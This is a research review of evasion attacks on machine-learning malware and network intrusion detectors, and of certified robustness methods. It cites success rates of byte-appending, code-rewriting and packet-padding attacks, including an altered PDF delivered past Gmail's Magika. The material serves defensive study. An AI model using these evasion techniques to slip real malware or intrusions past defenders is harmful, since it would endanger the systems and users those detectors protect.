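# Adversarial examples and certified robustness in malware and intrusion detectors

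## How do learned malware and intrusion detectors work, and how can their input be altered?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products search for malware in files, and network intrusion detection systems search for attacks in network traffic. Both long relied on signatures, rules that analysts write by hand to recognise one known threat or a small family of threats. Signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has analysed yet, and millions of new malware samples appear every day, as Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) observed in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. This is the main reason developers turned to machine learning. A learned detector is a classifier, a program that assigns labels. Its developers collect many files or traffic records already labelled "malicious" or "benign",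 and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters until its output mostly agrees with those labels. The developers hope it will then label new cases correctly too.

However, attackers control the detector's input. They can alter a file, or the size and timing of their traffic, until the detector's label changes. Researchers study how easily attackers can do this and which alterations can be mathematically proven not to change the label.

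Most of the file detectors in this research use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. That takes much more computing, and some malware checks for such an environment and behaves harmlessly inside it. But static detection is undecidable in general, as Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER*, the paper behind a widely used malware dataset. This means no algorithm can classify every possible program correctly, so every detector below is an approximation.

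### What the detectors read

The most direct design feeds the file itself to a neural network. Raff and colleagues built MalConv this way for Windows programs in the "portable executable" (PE) format. MalConv takes in up to about two million bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. It pads shorter files and cuts off the excess from longer ones, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes. Its first layer replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers (eight of them, according to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018)), because byte values have no natural order. The value 65 can be a letter in one part of a file and a piece of a machine instruction in another. The network then processes the sequence in separate windows of 500 bytes, roughly 4,000 in all, with 128 filters that each respond to a learned pattern. Only each filter's strongest response, wherever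 in the file it occurs, goes on to the final layers, which turn the 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malware.

Keeping only the strongest response makes the position of a pattern mostly irrelevant. This suits the PE format, whose parts can appear in almost any order if the internal pointers are correct. For the same reason, bytes added almost anywhere in the first 2 MB can in principle change the detector's output. Newer raw-byte detectors use Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still lists extreme input length as a major difficulty.

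Other detectors never see the file as such. A separate program first reduces it to a fixed list of measurements, called features, and the classifier computes on that list. EMBER set the standard for Windows files. Some of its features need no knowledge of the format:

- how often each of the 256 byte values occurs
- how random the bytes are in different stretches of the file
- counts and statistics of readable text, including web addresses and file paths

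The rest come from parsing the file: header fields, the names and sizes of its sections, and the functions it imports or exports. Since a list of imported functions can have any length, EMBER uses the "hashing trick", which assigns each name to one of a fixed number of counters. Imports fill 1,280 of the 2,351 entries in EMBER's first version.

The second version added the file's data directories (a table that points to its main parts), bringing the total to 2,381 features, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). BODMAS, a later dataset by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, uses the same 2,381 features for 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files from August 2019 to September 2020. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) extended the list to 2,568 in *EMBER2024*, but the older format remains in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026),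 for example, uses the classifier from 2018. That classifier is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each one is a small tree of yes-or-no tests on single features, and the trees' results are added to give one score.

Some researchers convert the file to an image and run an image classifier on it. In Oliveira's *Malware Analysis Datasets*, for instance, the bytes of a program become a 32 × 32-pixel greyscale image. The rescaling method gives each pixel the value of one nearby byte, so the image of a one-megabyte program keeps about one byte in a thousand.

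PDF files can also carry malware. A PDF is a collection of linked objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, with keywords that name each object's type. Many PDF detectors use this structure and metadata; *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) cites several. A simple detector counts how often each keyword occurs. Detectors can also work without structural information. Joyce and colleagues trained a PDF classifier on byte and text statistics alone, and it still separated malicious from benign documents well.

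Network detectors capture traffic, compute features from it and pass those features to a classifier, as *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes. The features may describe single packets or whole flows, where a flow is all the packets in one connection. Typical flow features are the number of bytes exchanged, the number of packets and the duration. Most such detectors ignore the content of the packets, because inspecting it is slow and encryption often makes it impossible. They can therefore recognise attacks that involve unusual volume or repetition, such as floods of requests, scans and password guessing, but are unlikely to detect an attack that consists of one malicious line of text. Many are anomaly-based, meaning they model normal traffic and flag departures from it. *Adversarial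 Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) notes that this approach produces more false alarms than signature-based detection.

### Score, threshold and false positive rate

A detector usually computes a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the input as malicious if the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

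With a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's classifier detected just under 93% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate below 0.1%. Allowing a rate of up to 1% raised detection above 98.2%. MalConv, which they trained on the same files, detected 92.2% and 97.3% at the same two limits. A company that scans a million benign files a day would get up to 1,000 false alarms at a rate of 0.1% and up to 10,000 at 1%. Many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues. A strict limit on false positives makes evasion easier because it raises the threshold that an attacker's file must score below.

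These results also depend on which malware is in the test set. In EMBER, a file counts as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy. EMBER2024 adds 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues measured their classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when every malicious file scores above every benign one. It fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on these files. Part of the drop is an artefact, because this measure falls when malicious files make up a smaller share of the test set. But a separate test with even fewer malicious files, all from families absent from the training data, still gave 0.899, so rarity cannot explain most of it. A detector that scores very well on an ordinary test set can therefore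 be weak against unusual malware, even if nobody designed that malware to evade it.

### Evasion attacks and where the idea came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gives the wrong label. When the input is malicious, the alteration happens after training, and the wrong label is "benign", this is an evasion attack. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.)

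Research on altering input to evade learned detectors began with spam filters, before modern neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the smallest changes that get a message through and the filter's designer plans for those changes. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows how the filter works. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones pass. They asked how many he must send to find a message that gets through with close to the smallest possible changes, and showed that a manageable number is enough for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature.

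Biggio, Corona and colleagues brought the problem to malware in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). They used the gradient to find the direction in feature space that lowers the detector's score fastest, and tested the method on PDF detectors. Attackers in this field are usually limited to adding content, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, reports that fewer than ten added keywords could defeat a linear detector. The survey also credits the 2013 paper with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable. The step from an altered list of numbers to an altered file that works remained loosely defined. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues formalized it in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, posted in 2019 and published in 2020. By their count, only about 40 of more than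 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many of those altered only the numbers, not actual files.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what he may change and what he wants. In the white-box case he knows everything, which Pierazzi and colleagues list as the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. In the black-box case he can only submit inputs and look at the output. If that output is just "malicious" or "benign", without a score, the setting is label-only, which is harder for the attacker because he cannot tell whether a change has brought him nearer to the threshold. He can also learn the label indirectly. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) points out that he can tell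 whether his traffic got through by whether the target acknowledges it.

An attacker without access to the model can also train a substitute and attack that. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another trained for the same task. Han and colleagues rely on transfer when the attacker sees none of the real detector's output.

Papers label the attacker's knowledge inconsistently. Han and colleagues use "grey-box" for their own attack, in which the attacker knows the features but nothing about the classifier, and also for earlier attacks that needed the classifier's feedback. Two "grey-box" results may therefore rest on quite different assumptions. Pierazzi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works.

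### Feature space and problem space

The problem space contains the real objects: programs that run, documents that open, traffic that a server accepts. The feature space contains the vectors on which the classifier computes. A feature mapping φ leads from one to the other, so that a file z has the feature vector x = φ(z). An attack in feature space looks for a change δ to the vector. For a detector with two labels, Pierazzi and colleagues' formulation comes down to

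minimise f(x + δ) = h_malicious(x + δ) − h_benign(x + δ), with δ within the limits Ω,

where each h measures how well the vector fits a label. The attack succeeds if f drops below zero. Ω holds the rules that one can state about features, for instance that some may go up but never down.

Finding a solution δ does not give the attacker a file, because φ generally has no inverse. Many files can share the same vector. For example, shuffling a program's bytes leaves its byte counts unchanged, but the shuffled program will not run. Other vectors correspond to no file. In EMBER's features, an attacker could set the number of web addresses to five and the frequency of the character "/" in readable text to zero, but no file can satisfy both.

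Images are much easier to alter than programs. Each pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255 independently of its neighbours, and a slightly changed picture is still valid, so an attacker can make exactly the change he calculated. In a program, changing one byte may turn one instruction into another or break a pointer. The same problem limits attacks on MalConv, even though it reads the bytes directly.

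Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of requirement for a real attack. The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code without removing any. The altered object must keep its semantics, so malware must still do its damage. It should look plausible to a human analyst, and it must survive preprocessing, such as a step that strips unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so attackers have to test whether the semantics are preserved. In their experiments with Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered app installs and runs in an emulator. This is a modest test, but they also only added code, which makes damage to the original functions less likely.

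Meeting these requirements changes the features further. For example, an attacker who adds a call to a system function must also supply its parameters and import its dependencies. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the modified file's features are x + δ + η. The attacker does not choose η, which may raise or lower the detector's score.

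Two theorems connect problem-space and feature-space attacks. First, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints Ω. The changes made to a file in a problem-space attack shift its features by some total amount. Because the rules for real files are at least as strict as Ω, that shift obeys Ω and is itself a feature-space attack. A proof that no feature-space attack exists would therefore cover real files too, provided that Ω permits everything a real change can do. Second, a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can produce every permitted shift exactly. This condition nearly holds for images but usually fails for software.

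Network traffic has the same gap. The attacker can alter only what his own devices send, the packets must still obey the protocol, and the attack must still work without taking more time or traffic than he will accept. Flow features also depend on one another, since extra packets add bytes and often lengthen the flow. Studies that edit features directly can violate these constraints. Alatwi and Morisset discuss IDSGAN, which generates evasive traffic records and was supposed to preserve the features each attack depends on. It altered two of them, so the records may not describe working attacks.

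### Measuring the size of a change

Stating how much alteration a detector can withstand requires a measure of distance. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines an input as adversarial if it belongs to a set of admissible inputs, lies within a stated distance of the original, and changes the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wants. This is a local property because it concerns only inputs near a given one. Three distances matter most for files and traffic.

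- The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single entry of a vector.
  From (3, 10, 0) to (4, 8, 0) the entries change by 1, −2 and 0.
  The L∞ distance is 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them and take the root.
  From (3, 10, 0) to (4, 8, 0) the squares are 1, 4 and 0.
  The L2 distance is √5, or about 2.24.
- The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.
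  From the bytes 77 90 144 0 to the bytes 77 90 17 144 0 takes one insertion.
  The edit distance is 1.

The last example shows why edit distance suits files. The two sequences differ at every position from the third byte onwards when compared position by position, and because their lengths differ, L∞ and L2 do not apply without padding. L∞ and L2 suit feature vectors, but they depend on the features' units. A distance of 1 is negligible for a file size in bytes but is the full range of a proportion between 0 and 1. Developers commonly rescale features to similar ranges before training, as *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* does, and a robustness figure then refers to the rescaled values.

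All three measures assume that the change must be small. This assumption comes from image research, where a person might notice a larger change. Nobody looks at a program's bytes before running it, so an attacker who can add a megabyte of harmless material with no drawback has little reason to stop at ten bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a cap on the feature-space change less relevant for real software than whether a change leaves the program working and believable.

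## How often do evasion attacks succeed, and do ordinary defences hold?

Published success rates for evasion attacks run from under 6% to 100%. Much of the spread depends on which changes the attacker may make and how much he knows about the detector. The rates also depend on whether the researchers altered working files and real packets or only feature vectors. The success rate is usually the share of altered malicious inputs that the detector labels benign, but some papers report how far the detection rate falls.

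### Adding content to a file

An attacker can add material that a program never uses with little risk of breaking the program. MalConv is sensitive to such additions because it mostly ignores where a pattern appears, so added bytes can supply patterns typical of benign software. Feature-based detectors are sensitive because many of their features are totals or averages over the whole file. For example, if an attacker adds a megabyte of material from benign software to a one-megabyte program, half of the bytes in EMBER's byte counts come from benign software.

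Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, use MAB-Malware, an attack program that combines additions of this kind with small edits to headers, section names and code. It needs only the detector's output, and it stops when the detector's label changes or it reaches a preset limit on changes. Against the EMBER classifier, it produced evasive versions of 98% of 1,026 files from the malware family DCRat, 93% of 2,216 from Mokes and 73% of 2,191 from Strab. The rates for malware in general are probably lower, because the researchers chose these families for the attack's high success rate against them.

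Commercial antivirus products are harder to evade. Jurečková and colleagues cite a 2023 test by two members of their group in which the best combination of attack programs had a 15.9% evasion rate against leading products. Even at that rate, an attacker who sends many files could get some through.

### Replacing or rearranging content

An attacker can also overwrite bytes that have no effect on how a file works, such as those in a comment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) did this to mislead Magika, a neural network that Google uses in Gmail to identify the type of an attachment. Gmail first checks attachments for known signatures, then uses Magika and other tools to choose a specialised malware scanner, such as one for PDF files or Windows programs. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner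 unsuited to the threat.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, regardless of the file's size. The researchers had full knowledge of the model because Google had published it and ran the same version in Gmail. When they ignored whether the file still worked, changing five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, changing only bytes that leave the file working. Under this restriction, 90% success took thirteen bytes, almost 1% of what Magika reads, and every attempt succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes changed.

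Attackers can also change a program's code without changing what it does, since different instructions can have the same effect. Adding 4 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −4, but the bytes in the file differ. A detector that has learned byte patterns may respond differently to the two versions. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested MalConv with an attack that moves pieces of code to a new part of the program. The attacker had full knowledge of MalConv and could increase a file's size by up to 5%. MalConv detected 80% of 2,765 malicious files before the change and 38% afterwards.

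### Padding, delaying and inserting packets

Flow features are mostly totals and rates, and the sender influences many of them. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts common features by how much control an outside attacker has over them. The attacker can directly change the duration of a flow and the number of packets and bytes he sends. These changes also alter total counts and rates. For example, if he sends the same ten packets over two seconds instead of one, the packet rate halves. He cannot change the protocol, the port numbers or the amount of traffic the target sends back.

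The success of such changes depends heavily on what the attacker can see in advance. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this on internet censorship classifiers, which use at most the first 30 packets to identify a connection's application. Its attack pads or delays packets so that blocked traffic looks like that of one particular permitted application. It never shrinks, reorders or adds packets, and it sends no test queries to the real classifier. The attack succeeded in 82.0% of cases on one dataset and 81.8% on another when the attacker knew all the packets beforehand, but in 33.2% and 5.6% when the attacker had to act on each packet without knowing the next.

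Wu and colleagues treat the higher figures as an upper bound, because future packets are not known in live traffic. An attacker who scripts his own traffic would probably fall between the lower and higher figures, since he knows what he will send but not exactly how the target will reply. The results apply only roughly to intrusion detection. An intruder's traffic only needs to be labelled "benign", which should be easier than imitating one chosen application. But NetGuise relies on a cooperating computer on the far side of the censor, which an intruder attacking a stranger's server does not have.

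Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested intrusion detectors directly but altered only their feature vectors. She used eight attack methods to create adversarial examples against one neural network, then tested them on that network and 14 other detectors. On average, the detectors recognised 87% of the malicious records in the original test set and 67% after she added the altered ones. The paper reports an average success rate of 0.56 in its results but 0.41 in its abstract, and the detection figures and test set sizes support the higher number. Since nothing in the experiment ensured that real packets could produce the altered values, this rate measures how sensitive the classifiers are to altered features and may well overstate the danger to a real network.

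### Do the same changes fool other detectors?

An attacker who cannot examine the real detector needs adversarial examples that transfer to it. Salman and colleagues found that adversarial programs made for one malware detector are generally less effective against others. They tested two other detectors on the files that had cut MalConv's detection rate from 80% to 38%. One was a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on a subset of EMBER's features, and its detection rate fell only from 77% to 74%. The other was ssdeep, which computes short fingerprints of successive pieces of a file and compares them with a stored list. Its rate fell from 100% to 97%, but the list contained the original of every test file, so this result shows only that the altered files still resembled their originals.

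Attacks on the other two detectors had similar results. When the researchers targeted the random forest, its detection rate fell from 60% to 46% and MalConv's did not change, but the attack software could process only about a third of the malware in this test. When they targeted ssdeep, its detection rate fell to 17%, and the random forest's fell from 85% to 75%.

Attacks transferred much better in two of the other studies. Nasr and colleagues trained a substitute for Magika and used it to build the attack. With ten bytes changed, 35% of the files also fooled Magika, compared with about 90% when the attacker had access to Magika itself. The rate rose when they trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. In Alatawi's test, the three most transferable methods had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors.

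The results probably differ because the detectors had more in common in some studies than in others. The substitutes for Magika read the same bytes as the original and learned from similar data, and Alatawi's detectors all used the same flow features. Salman and colleagues' detectors used raw bytes, computed features and fingerprints, so a change that affected one could have almost no effect on another. This suggests that a company gains more from combining detectors that examine different properties than from running several versions of one design.

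Salman and colleagues also combined their three detectors and tested the combination on 606 malicious and 101 benign files. When at least two detectors had to agree, the combination caught 94% of the original malware and flagged 1% of the benign files. After the attack on MalConv, it caught 76% of the malware. When a single vote was enough, it caught almost 99% of the altered malware but also flagged 40% of the benign files, too many for any company to accept. Each attack targeted only one of the three detectors. An attacker who knew about the combination would try to fool at least two. The researchers expect that this would require larger changes, which could make the file easier to detect.

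### Deployed products and real attackers

The Gmail study is the best evidence here that such an attack can work against a deployed product. With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent one altered malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. This single demonstration started with a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and the researchers also had to get past separate rules on file names. The 90% success rate therefore applies only to Magika, not to Gmail's protection as a whole.

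Google has since deployed a more robust version of Magika. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes, but does not have the new model's parameters, succeeds against it in 20% of cases. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the attack difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

Criminals may not use such methods in practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared academic research with practice and concluded that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. Its cases include 100 evasive phishing pages and a 2021 anti-phishing contest, so it bears less directly on malware and network intrusion. But papers on network detectors make similar arguments. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues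 that these attacks are impractical, especially against detectors whose models keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally can't access a deployed model's gradients. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model.

Nasr and colleagues also know of very few cases in which real attackers used gradients to cause harm. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods. The small number of known cases is good evidence that gradient-based attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that they would fail. A company that misses an evasive file often has no record of it. The easier methods are often forms of evasion too, since malware authors already encrypt or rewrite their programs to produce many variants. A defence that stops only gradient-based attacks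 would do little against these methods.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training. The developers attack their own detector, add the successful adversarial examples to the training data with the correct label "malicious", and train again. In a slightly simplified form of Jurečková and colleagues' notation, the goal is to choose the detector's parameters θ so as to

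minimise over θ: the average over training files x of [ max over δ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the detector, y is the correct label and S(x) contains all changes that leave the file working. The loss L is large when the detector is wrong. The inner part of the formula selects the attacker's best change to each file, and the outer part selects the detector that does best against those changes. Developers cannot search all of S(x), so they use the changes that an attack program finds.

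One round of retraining on evasive files is often not enough, because the attacker can adapt to the new detector. Jurečková and colleagues therefore ran several rounds. In each, they attacked the latest detector with MAB-Malware, then added the evasive files it produced to the training data for the next detector. They did this separately for three malware families, using a random forest on EMBER's features. The table gives the share of altered test files that evaded each detector and the number of new evasive training files in each round.

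| Malware family | Standard training | One retraining | Repeated retraining | New evasive files per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

Retraining once worked well for Mokes but hardly at all for DCRat, where the attack kept finding a full batch of 155 evasive files for three rounds before it failed. After repeated retraining, the evasions that still succeeded also took more queries. For Strab, the average rose from 31 against the original detector to 3,118 against the final one.

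These are large improvements, but the experiment was small. Each family had only 250 malicious and 250 benign files for training and testing together, and the percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious test files per family (1.89% is one file in 53). If the true evasion rate were 5%, a test on 50 files would show no evasions about one time in thirteen. A similar number of benign files is too few to check whether the detector meets a false positive limit of 0.1% or even 1%. More importantly, the researchers used MAB-Malware both to train the detector and to test it. They describe the setting as a worst case in which the attacker has full access to the model, but MAB-Malware does not fully use that access. The results show that the detector resists MAB-Malware, a narrower claim than the "near-total immunity" in the abstract.

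Intrusion detectors show a similar pattern. In Alatawi's study, adversarial training lowered the attacks' average success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. The rates for two of the strongest attacks fell to 0.05 and 0.03, but two others still succeeded at rates of 0.44 and 0.39. Combining several detectors without adversarial training did not help on average, as attacks on the three combinations had success rates between 0.52 and 0.60. Her own defence, an adversarially trained ensemble, reduced the average to 0.03. However, it was trained on examples from the same eight attack methods, and all the test examples targeted the original neural network, so none of the attacks were adapted to the new defence.

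Wu and colleagues retrained the censor's classifier and NetGuise in turn for four rounds. NetGuise still succeeded in 43.5% of cases afterwards, so regular retraining did not remove the problem. This test used the easier setting, in which NetGuise has access to all the packets beforehand, so the rate in live use would probably be lower.

### What happens under a stronger test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows how much a robustness result can depend on the quality of the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight Android malware detectors, seven of which had some adversarial defence. Each app is represented by 10,000 features, each set to 1 if the app has a certain property, such as a permission, and 0 if it does not. Gradient methods suggest fractional changes, such as raising a feature from 0 to 0.3,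 which must then be rounded to 0 or 1. Earlier tests rounded crudely and often used few search steps and the same settings for every detector.

Changing only the rounding method raised one established attack's success rate against an undefended network from 49%, with the better of two common methods, to 100% with the new method. The network had appeared robust only because of a weakness in the test. The researchers then designed a new attack for features of this kind and ran it with full knowledge of each detector.

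Four of the defences add a second model to detect adversarial examples. An oblivious attacker, who does not know about this model, may fool the malware detector but not the second model. An adaptive attacker looks for a change that fools both. Against these four defences, the new attack succeeded in over 90% of cases with fewer than ten changed features, and in every case with 20.

Adversarially trained detectors were harder to fool with small changes, but with unlimited changes the new attack evaded two of them in 99.45% and 96.62% of cases. The strongest defence, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with a second model. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks had each succeeded against it in less than 16.55% of cases, even with unlimited changes. The new attack succeeded in 36.34% of cases with fewer than ten changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% without a limit. An older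 attack reached 79.90% once the researchers had tuned it properly.

These attacks altered feature vectors, and the study does not show that each result corresponds to a working app. Real attackers would probably succeed less often. But the earlier tests that made PAD-SMA look strong also used gradient-based attacks, so comparing the old and new results is still informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported a similar pattern in image classifiers. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. Many of them made gradients useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples, so standard attacks failed and new ones succeeded.

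A measured evasion rate is a lower bound on the rate the best possible attack would achieve. If an attack evades a detector on 2% of a set of files, the best attack would evade it on at least 2%, but the test sets no upper limit. The attack may have failed on the rest because no evasive change exists, or because it searched badly or stopped too early. The trend over several rounds can also mislead. For Strab, the number of new evasive files fell from 128 to 118 to 25, then rose to 99 in the next round.

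## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how is it computed?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the detector's label. It therefore rules out every attack limited to those changes, which a failed attack does not. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

For a detector f and an input x, the claim that needs proof is

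f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x),

where S(x) is the set of altered inputs that the certificate should cover. Researchers call this property local robustness. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, let S(x) contain everything within a fixed distance of x, measured by L2, L∞ or a related norm. But S(x) could also contain every file that results from appending 1,000 bytes to x. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ such files, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so nobody could test them one by one.

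The usefulness of the proof depends on the choice of S(x). Meng and colleagues warn that if the permitted change is negligible, the proof is weak evidence of real robustness. If the change is too large, S(x) may include inputs that deserve a different label. Appending bytes avoids this second problem because malware with a megabyte of harmless data at the end is still malware. The problem remains for a large region in feature space, which may also contain the vectors of benign programs.

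When S(x) is defined by a distance, the certified radius is the largest distance within which the method has proved that the label stays the same. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a sound radius must be smaller than the distance to the nearest input with another label. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance. If a file has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attack succeeds with a change of 0.8, the nearest adversarial example is more than 0.5 and at most 0.8 away.

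A program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never labels a non-robust input robust, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. When a sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown", there may be an adversarial example nearby, or the method may be too crude to rule one out.

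### Certifying test files and certifying new files

Developers can certify labelled test files before they deploy a detector. They usually report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. This is a lower bound on the detector's accuracy on those test files under attacks within radius r.

Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious test files. A verifier certifies 700 of the 950, and an attack program that makes only permitted changes gets 100 of the other 250 past the detector. Under the best possible permitted attack, the detector would still catch between 700 and 850 files. The remaining 150 files are undecided, and a better verifier or a better attack could reduce that number.

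Certified accuracy usually combines malicious and benign inputs. The share of malicious files that are both detected and certified is more informative about evasion, but like any detection rate, it should be reported with a false positive rate. The bound describes only the test files, so it applies to new malware only to the extent that new malware resembles them.

The other use is to certify a new file when it arrives. Nobody knows the correct label at that point, so the certificate shows only that the detector's label is stable. If the detector mistakes malware for a benign program, it may make the same mistake for every similar file, and a verifier can then certify the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or adversarial. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius around the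 adversarial example within which the classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong label.

If a new file is certified as benign to a radius of 0.5, the detector labels everything within 0.5 of it benign. An attacker therefore cannot have produced the file by altering one that the detector would have flagged, unless the alteration was larger than 0.5. The file could still be malware that the detector would have missed without any alteration.

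### Estimates that resemble certificates

Some robustness scores, such as CLEVER, look like certified radii but prove nothing. CLEVER samples how steeply a classifier's output changes near an input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER under "certified robustness metrics" but also describes it as an estimate.

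The scores were below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks such as ping sweeps and above 8.0 for password guessing. They may help indicate which attacks are easier to disguise. But a score of 8 does not rule out an adversarial example at a distance of 1, because the sampling may have missed the point where the output changes most steeply. The score also has no stated probability of being wrong, so it is not even a probabilistic certificate.

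### Interval bound propagation

Most verifiers are built for neural networks, which alternate between two kinds of step. In one, the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In the other, it applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny detector with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work:

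- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score = h1 − h2

The detector labels an input malicious if the score is above 0.7. For x = (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5, so the score is 1.0 and the label is "malicious". Suppose the attacker can raise or lower each value in x by up to 0.1. The verifier checks whether the score can fall to 0.7 or below.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

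1. x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6].
2. x1 + x2 lies in [1.3, 1.7] and x1 − x2 in [0.3, 0.7].
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The score is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Part of the range [0.6, 1.4] is below the threshold, so the answer is "unknown". But the input is robust. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers, so the score equals (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies in [0.8, 1.2].

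The intervals are too wide because they treat h1 and h2 as independent. A score of 0.6 requires h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0.7, but h1 = 1.3 requires x1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.7 requires x1 = 1.1, so no single input produces both. The same error halves the certified radius in this example. If each input can change by up to r, the intervals give a minimum score of 1 − 4r, while the true minimum is 1 − 2r. Intervals therefore certify only changes below 0.075, although the label is stable for all changes below 0.15.

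In a deep network this loss of information can recur at every layer, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything. But computing the ranges takes only a little more computation than classifying the input normally. Developers can also include the interval bounds in training, so that the network learns parameters that keep the ranges narrow. The resulting network is easier to certify but often less accurate on unaltered inputs.

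### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. In the example above, it carries the expressions x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 through the network instead of two separate ranges. Subtracting one from the other cancels x1 and leaves the exact range [0.8, 1.2].

The method is no longer exact when the number entering a ReLU can be either negative or positive. The ReLU's graph then has a bend inside the range, and no single straight line matches it. The verifier instead encloses the graph between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is

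ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

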